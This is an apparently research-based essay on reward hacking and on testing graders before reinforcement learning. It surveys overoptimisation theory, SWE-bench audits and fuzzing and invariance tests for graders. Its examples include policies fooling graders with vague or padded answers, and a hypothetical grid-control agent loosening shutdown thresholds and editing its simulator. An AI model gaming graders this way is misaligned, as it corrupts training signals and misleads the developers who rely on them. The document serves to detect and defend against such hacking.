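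Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 samples per prompt. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

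$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling on reward by only about 12%. In the main experiment, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

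*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. But *Whether or Where?* (2026) warns that even if every prompt has a single peak, the average over prompts can have several, for instance when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. A developer who stops at the first decline in the average may therefore stop too soon, and should plot groups like these separately.

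### Can a simplified proxy be immune?

One might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this hope a precise form. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

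$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the first reward and lowers the second. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. Any switch that raises the proxy then adds at least one counted room and loses at most the kitchen, so the total worth to the owner can't fall. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Switching from cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the worth to the owner from 1.9 to 1.

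Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens once all random policies are available, unless the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst policy. A mixture follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, so both rewards rise with $\lambda$. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same value as the mixture with $\lambda = a$ under one reward and the mixture with $\lambda = b$ under the other. If $a$ and $b$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ under one reward and lower under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $a$ must equal $b$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

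The theorem still holds if only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are allowed. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies do exist if only a finite list of policies is allowed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the condition for this: the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal. A language model's word probabilities can be adjusted continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite list.

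The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The definition even counts policies that score badly on the proxy but are very good in other respects. Skalse and colleagues give the harmless example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A developer should therefore assume that a proxy is hackable in this sense, and measure whether the hacks are large and whether optimisation reaches them.

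### Why early progress can reverse

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimised for a proxy. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides, and each reward increases in a particular direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid improves both. At a side, however, the policy has to turn and move along it, which may improve only the proxy.

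Neth illustrates this with two goods, $x$ and $y$, whose total can't exceed 5, and a proxy that counts only $y$. From $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, optimisation first raises $y$ to 3, where the total reaches its limit, and then trades $x$ for $y$ until $x = 0$ and $y = 5$.

| True value | At the start | At the limit | At the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 2y$ | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| $3x + y$ | 7 | 9 | 5 |

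The proxy follows the same path in both rows, and the true value rises at first in both. An observer therefore can't tell the harmless case from the harmful one by watching the early part of training.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible gain, where $\theta$ is the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, sliding along the limit earns 0.71 of the steepest gain. For $3x + y$, the angle is about 72°, whose sine is 0.95, so training stops at the limit. For $x + 2y$, the angle is about 27°, whose sine is 0.45, so training continues.

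Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real training runs. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle $\theta$. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the policy may do as badly as it would with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement, so the guarantee depends on first comparing the proxy with the true objective.

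### Proxies that correlate with the truth

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a score that tracks the goal there. It therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, and calls the proxy hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence a stream of human drivers, and higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left drivers there waiting indefinitely.

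Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's, and it penalises increases in rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. Raising an exploit's frequency from one in 1,000 to 10% gives a $\chi^2$ of about 10. If the exploit starts at one in a million, $\chi^2$ is about 10,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.37 to 1.06 nats. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never shows.

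In the traffic simulator, unrestricted training on speed lowered the true reward from the base policy's −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). With a $\chi^2$ penalty, the true reward instead rose to −1.15, compared with −0.93 when training on the true reward. In a simulator of insulin treatment, unrestricted training lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). Penalising unusual actions prevented nearly all of that decline but did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual combinations of states and actions raised the true reward to −47.6. For a chatbot, $\chi^2$ and KL penalties gave similar results. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

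### How much information a safe objective needs

The most pessimistic result concerns agents far more capable than those in any of these experiments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They ask how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward if a highly capable agent is to maximise it safely. Under their assumptions the number of bits is at least

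$$\frac{1}{p}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value. $v$ is roughly the value the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, while a label recording which of two outcomes a person prefers supplies at most one bit.

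The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and must identify acceptable ones for every contingency. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator. A designer could forbid both actions once they were known, but couldn't forbid every alternative in advance. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

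The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they make the further simplifying assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The result also assumes that the agent maximises a fixed proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy with very little information can still do good if the optimisation is weak enough.

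"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold, because a result that falls short of the best possible one may still be an improvement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that baseline, but a catastrophe requires undoing much of what people have built. A hackable pair or a falling curve does not imply a loss that large.

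### When a test needs optimisation pressure

The rare exploit is the strongest reason to test under optimisation pressure, because the calculation assumes only that the policy sometimes produces an exploit and that the grader overrates it. Correlated proxies are another reason. A hackable proxy, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, agrees with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, so a test that checks only for this agreement has almost no power to detect the flaw.

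The theorems on unhackable rewards and on consequentialist objectives are reasons not to accept a proxy merely because it looks like a harmless simplification, though they don't show that any particular proxy will fail. If errors were independent and normal, a random sample would be enough to estimate how much of the gain was real, and heavier optimisation would do no harm. But a developer can't confirm that errors have this form from ordinary outputs alone, since those contain few examples from the tail.

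How much optimisation pressure a test needs depends on how the developer plans to use the score. For a product that picks the best of 16 answers, sampling a few hundred per prompt is a demanding test, but it may be far too weak for a long reinforcement learning run. Matching the two methods by KL divergence doesn't solve this, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same effect. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, so a developer might test up to the scores that training is likely to reach. Even then, best-of-$n$ can select only from what the current policy produces in a feasible number of samples, while training may lead the policy to exploits it would almost never have produced at the start.

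## Writing claims about a reward that a test can refute

A developer who trains a model on maths problems might say that the grader gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody can test that description yet, because it doesn't define "final answer" or "correct". For example, it doesn't specify whether 12/36 earns the reward when the key has 1/3, or whether a response that offers both 12 and 15 has a final answer. Before testing it, the developer has to turn the description into claims about scores and name an observation that would show each claim to be false.

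| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Limit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent forms score alike | 1/3 gets 1 and 12/36 gets 0 | 1% of rewrites, in each category |
| Contradictory answers score 0 | "The answer is 12, or 15" gets 1 | No cases |
| Irrelevant text changes nothing | A wrong answer gets 1 after someone adds a polite opening | No cases from 0 to 1, 1% from 1 to 0 |
| A better answer never scores lower | Three of four solutions get 1, and all four get 0 | No cases |

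*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, mentions software tests for such claims. Invariance tests check that a change makes no difference to the result, and directional expectation tests check that a change moves the result in a specified direction.

### Making the claims precise

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) points out that 43 and 43.0 are the same answer to a maths problem but not when the task is to copy text from an image. The developer therefore needs to list the answer forms that the grader must handle. Xin calls this list a contract, and counts a rejection as a defect only if the contract covers that form. When Xin gave three graders answers in scientific notation, one accepted all of them and the other two accepted none. Rejecting these answers is a defect only if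 the developer's problems call for scientific notation.

Contradiction is also hard to define, because a response can give several answers without contradicting itself. "The answer is 12. No, I forgot a term, so it is 15" is a correction. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reprints the prompt for xVerify, a small model trained as a grader, which instructs it to use the last answer if later answers correct earlier ones, and to reject the response if the final answer is unclear. Some questions also have several solutions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which one strict checker rejected a response that put four correct pairs of numbers in separate boxes. The claim should therefore cover only answers that can't all be right. A developer may want to add that a response must give a specific answer, since the GLM researchers saw a policy learn to answer a counting question with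 "a correct number between 0 and 10", which fooled some model-based graders.

Text in a response is irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer or, where the developer cares about reasoning, the argument for it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) inserted empty characters and garbled text into responses. This easily fooled graders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but graders that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool. The judge that Cai and colleagues tested accepted a response with empty answer boxes.

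The claim that a better answer never scores lower needs a ranking of answers that people would agree on without looking at the score. For example, they would agree that a complete set of solutions is better than a partial one. The claim allows ties, so a grader that gives both sets a score of 1 passes. If the developer wants only complete sets to earn the reward, that has to be a separate claim.

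All these claims should come from the task, not from the grader's code. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a good way to test a numerical checker, which is to shift a number by 0.99 and by 1.01 times the permitted error and see whether the verdict changes. But the checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 would pass this test, because it applies its tolerance exactly as written. Testing the claim that whole-number answers must match exactly would catch the error.

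### Setting the limits

It is safer to decide how accurate a grader must be before measuring it, because a developer who already knows that it accepts 95% of equivalent answers may be tempted to decide that 95% is enough. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, set limits in advance for a panel of two language models that flags coding tasks whose tests would reject some correct solutions. The panel had to catch at least 70% of the tasks known to have this fault and flag at most 15% of those known to be fine. They adjusted the panel's prompt on 138 tasks, froze the prompt, and ran the panel once on another 206, where it caught 89% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. These limits suit a tool that picks out tasks for closer inspection, but would be far too loose for a reward.

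The limits in the table are illustrative. They are stricter for undeserved rewards than for missed ones because training can make a rare exploit common. A limit of "no cases" means little unless the claim also states the number of trials. If 1% of cases would fail, it takes about 300 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Each category needs its own limit, since an average can hide a complete failure. The checker that accepts 10,001 accepted 16% of all the off-by-one answers that Xin tried, but 100% of those for large keys. The developer should also decide in advance how to count crashes. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, though it was right about all the others. If the training code scores a crash as 0, the policy loses the reward for a correct answer, just as if the checker had rejected it.

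### Checking the reward values

A grader can satisfy every claim in the table and still encourage the wrong behaviour, because someone also has to choose how much each outcome is worth. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Some checks cover warning signs in the design, such as omitting an outcome that matters or counting one twice. Another tests whether a reward favours a method over a result. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly had such rewards, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

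Knox and colleagues' simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total.

A further check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G_{\text{crash}}$, $G_{\text{parked}}$ and $G_{\text{success}}$ be the total rewards for crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good, according to the reward, when the probability $p$ of arriving safely satisfies

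$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Suppose a car earns 100 points for a full trip, 50 for half a trip and 0 for staying parked, and loses 100 for a crash. A trip that ends in a crash halfway then totals −50, so the reward favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three. If the crash penalty were only 40 points, even a trip certain to end in a halfway crash would score higher than staying parked. For the reward to favour driving only when the car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points, which few designers would guess.

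Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.) A huge crash penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this by starting training from a policy that already drives well, or by raising the penalty gradually to its proper value.

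The same calculation applies to the maths grader once the model is allowed to answer "I don't know". A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that guessing is then always the best policy for an unsure model. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering, so answering pays only when

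$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that any fixed penalty gives only one threshold. For competition problems, where a wrong guess hurts nobody, a penalty of 0 may be fine. For a model that will tutor children, the developer should state how confident the model ought to be before it answers, and check that the reward sets that threshold.

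### Choosing a reference

For some claims, the right answer is known from how the test is built. For example, adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, so nobody has to judge the result. For the responses that a policy actually writes, the developer needs a reference, which is a check more trustworthy than the grader.

Known solutions take little effort to reuse, and a persuasive response can't sway the people who wrote them. But the maths grader already relies on an answer key, and comparing the grader with the same key can't reveal a wrong entry. Even experts' keys contain many errors. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and took 10% as a conservative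 estimate. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

An exact oracle computes the verdict instead of looking it up. For example, a program can substitute a proposed root into an equation, or Lean can check a proof. The weak point is the formal version of the problem, which may not match the original. AI formalised 18 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found vacuous and unprovable statements.

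A stricter or more capable grader may be too slow for training but can still label thousands of responses for a test. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses, then compared its labels with human labels on 1,000. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. The developer needs this comparison because a stricter grader can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a study of MBPP, a set of programming problems, in which extended tests rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, but only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection.

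A policy can't tailor its code to hidden tests unless they leak, but the tests can still reflect their author's assumptions about how a solution should look. A panel of experts can judge whether a solution serves its purpose, even in cases that no rule anticipated. Panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree, so developers usually have to reserve them for a sample of responses and for disputed verdicts.

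### OpenAI's two audits

A developer who wanted a trusted check on a coding reward might well have chosen the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives a model a real software repository and a description of a problem, then runs tests taken from the change that originally fixed the problem. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500.

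In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI returned to 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked any fault they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had material faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
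- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One came from a change that had fixed three bugs, of which the description covered one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because selecting items that models fail also concentrates labelling errors, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows for image benchmarks. Even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Passing a task also didn't always demonstrate skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

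*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's subsequent audit of the replacement. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the repository and permission to run code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

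Both reviews sorted the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests accept only one implementation, and underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They differed most on low coverage, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This gap is worrying for anyone who plans to audit a reward with agents alone, because low-coverage tests reward incomplete work.

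OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. The 480 isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts, because in 228 of those tasks the main repair was to the grading setup or the description of the environment.

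### Deciding what is at fault

When the grader and the reference disagree, the fault may lie with either of them or with the task statement. The developer can narrow it down in this order:

1. Run the case again and look for a breakdown. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues traced 44 failed runs to a grader that couldn't install its own test files over a file the agent had edited. The solutions had nothing to do with it.

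2. Check whether the task statement settles the disputed detail. Aggarwal and Hu imagine competent developers who have read the statement but not the tests or the original solution, and ask whether every correct fix they might write would pass. The surrounding code may settle what the statement leaves open, which is why OpenAI gave its agents the repository. *TestJack* (2026) has a rule that is easier to automate. It treats a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most models that pass the task ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE had underspecified prompts, although its authors had written them from scratch.

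3. If the detail is open, decide whether it belongs in the statement. Dan and colleagues required the statement to describe any behaviour that the tests check, but not how the original author programmed it. In one task the tests expected an application to appear as "Sample", while agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". The statement was at fault, and an added phrase fixed it. In the `get_annotation` case the test was at fault, because users of the diagram tool don't care what its functions are called.

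4. If the statement does settle the matter, have someone solve the problem again without seeing the key or the verdict. A new solution that contradicts the key, and survives checking, puts the reference at fault. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a way to choose which keys to recheck, by looking for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But strong models can share a mistake, so the pattern is a reason to solve the problem again and not a reason to change the key.

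5. If the new solution confirms the reference, the grader is at fault.

Cai and colleagues give a case that the maths grader's developer could work through. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The answer key gives 448/15625, and a model answered 0.028672. The two are exactly equal and nothing in the problem requires a fraction, so a grader that rejects the decimal is wrong. If the problem had asked for a fraction in lowest terms, the rejection would be right. If the developer wanted a fraction but didn't ask for one, the problem statement needs changing.

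More than one part can be wrong, and OpenAI's engineers often gave a task several labels. Loosening the grader until the disagreement disappears doesn't show that it was too strict. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests that their panel had flagged, and 61% of 2,186 failed solutions then passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed solutions also passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of them, the solutions they inspected had fixed the reported bug but missed a related case that the original test would have caught.

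## Testing a grader before any model trains on it

A developer can run a grader on any output, including a handwritten one, so they can look for the grader's flaws before training. The easiest tests use answers that the developer has altered in a known way, for example by adding a mistake to a correct one.

### Fuzzing with a loose and a strict grader

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many awkward generated inputs and recording which ones it mishandles. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this to graders for maths answers, code and tool calls. (A tool call is a structured request, here in the data format JSON, with which a model asks other software to do something such as send an email.) The procedure has five stages:

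1. Write seed tasks with known answers.
2. Mutate the answers in specified ways, such as adding a contradictory answer or deleting a required field, and label each result correct or incorrect.
3. Run a loose grader and a stricter one on the same answers.
4. Save every decision.
5. Calculate error rates from the saved records alone, and inspect the disagreements.

Suppose the task is to add 17 and 25, and one mutated answer is "I first got 42, but the final answer is 45." A grader that checks only the first number in a response accepts this answer. A stricter grader that checks the number after "final answer" rejects it, and the disagreement is logged as a candidate exploit. If both graders accepted the answer, comparing them would not expose the error, so the labels from the second stage are needed to catch it.

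Over ten runs with different random seeds, the loose graders accepted 83% of incorrect maths answers, 87% of incorrect tool calls and 56% of incorrect programs. The strict graders accepted none. Ray also added the strict graders' checks one at a time to see which of them made the difference:

| Task | Loosest grader | Wrong answers accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | First number matches the key: 83% | Require a marked final answer: 23%. Reject contradictions: 23%. Tighten the numerical tolerance: 0% |
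| Tool calls | Required fields are present: 87% | Check the tool's name: 75%. Check the values: 37%. Reject extra fields: 25%. Reject duplicate fields: 12%. Allow no text around the JSON: 0% |
| Code | Printed text counts as a result: 55% | Count only returned values: 26%. Add hidden tests: 0% |

The effect of a check depends on which checks came before it. Rejecting contradictions removed no wrong answers, but the requirement for a marked answer may already have removed the contradictory ones. The wrong answers that remained were numerical near misses, since a tighter tolerance removed them all. To find out whether a check is redundant, a developer can remove it from the finished grader and run the cases again. A check can also be useful without lowering the false positive rate. Ray's code grader gained a time limit after that rate had already reached zero, and the limit stops an endless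 loop from hanging the grader.

Ray planted the bugs and then wrote mutations to trigger them, so the high error rates don't measure how common such bugs are. The more informative result is that a plain program on an ordinary computer could find these bugs and show which check removed each group. The strict graders' perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had checks designed for the same mistakes as the mutations. Ray calls the strict grader a proxy for correctness and claims zero errors only for the generated cases.

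Ray also let two simple search methods choose answers by reward alone. With the loose maths grader, they reached an average reward of about 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only about 16% of the answers they chose. Both methods picked from a fixed pool of templates, so this result doesn't show how often a language model would find the same bugs.

A developer's own strict grader should fail in different ways from the grader under test. Two programs that share an answer extractor will share its mistakes. Two language models may not be independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Still, a second configuration of the same software can be useful, because each disagreement between the two is a case to investigate. In Xin's audit of maths checkers, two configurations of one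 library disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the answer key.

### When a low false positive rate means little

When every test case is a wrong answer, as in Ray's main tests of tool calls and code, the test can't measure false negatives. A grader that rejects everything, perhaps because it has crashed, would get a perfect result, with a false positive rate of zero.

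Something close to this happened when Ray ran some of the cases through existing open-source software:

| Software | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Cases it could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Final-answer checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | No correct cases | 0 of 80 |

The jsonschema library checks whether JSON data has a specified structure. It accepted none of the 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The result therefore doesn't show whether it would accept a well-formed call with the wrong email address.

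The SymPy checker's zero false positives are better evidence, though weaker than they first appear. The checker accepted all 40 correct answers, but it parsed and rejected only 36 of the 60 wrong ones and failed to parse the other 24. All ten of math-verify's false positives gave the right value in ordinary prose instead of the final-answer format that Ray required. Accepting them is a defect only if the developer's own list of permitted answer forms excludes such prose.

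A safer test takes an answer that the grader accepts and changes only its content. If the grader accepts "Final answer: 42" and rejects "Final answer: 43", the format can't be the reason for the rejection. The developer should also include correct answers in every form the grader is supposed to handle, and count parsing failures separately from rejections.

A reward model can have the same problem without any parsing failure. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers in one study but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An average false negative rate can also be misleading. Another grader they discuss, which works without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. A developer who tested it mainly on easy problems would think it almost never rejected correct responses.

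### Changing what should not matter

Invariance tests check that a harmless change doesn't affect the score. They don't need a stricter grader, and often the tester doesn't need to know whether the original answer was right. In Xin's audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle.

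Evaluator stress tests extend the idea to learned graders. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, proposed them as a way to detect the gaming of proxies, and revised and retitled the paper in January 2026. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, then adapted the approach to process reward models, which are graders that score each step of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer. They made three kinds of change:

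- They added steps that only restate earlier ones.
- They reordered steps that don't depend on each other.
- They added confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

It is easy to see how the added steps could help if a grader averages its step scores. Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$. The solution's score changes by

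$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

If a grader averages step scores, adding two restatements that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, although the solution contains nothing new. Restatements are often safe because a true sentence remains true when repeated. But padding lowers the score if the grader scores the restatements below the solution's average.

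EST-PRM tested five such graders on 4,687 solutions to maths problems, after putting an error into half of the solutions it generated. It measured how well scores correlated with correctness before and after each change, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

| Grader | Correlation before | Drop after padding | Drop after reordering | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
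|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 22% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 48% | 22% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 12% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 39% | 15% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 2% | 1% |

Qwen's grader had the highest correlation with correctness on unaltered solutions, yet padding raised nearly half of its scores. Correlation on unaltered solutions would therefore have been a poor guide to which grader's scores are hardest to inflate. Confident phrases had less effect. They lowered no grader's correlation by more than 0.02, though they raised 14% of Qwen's scores by more than a tenth.

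Padding cut the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correctness by a third. A developer who looked only at the average score might miss this and conclude that padding doesn't raise scores, because the average fell by 0.027. Unrelated filler text reduced the correlation by only 0.012, which suggests that the kind of padding matters as well as the extra length.

RLHFlow's grader looks the most robust in the table, but its scores had little relation to correctness in the first place. A grader that gave every solution 0.5 would pass every invariance test. Testing a grader therefore also requires changes that *should* move the score, such as inserting an arithmetic error in the middle of a solution.

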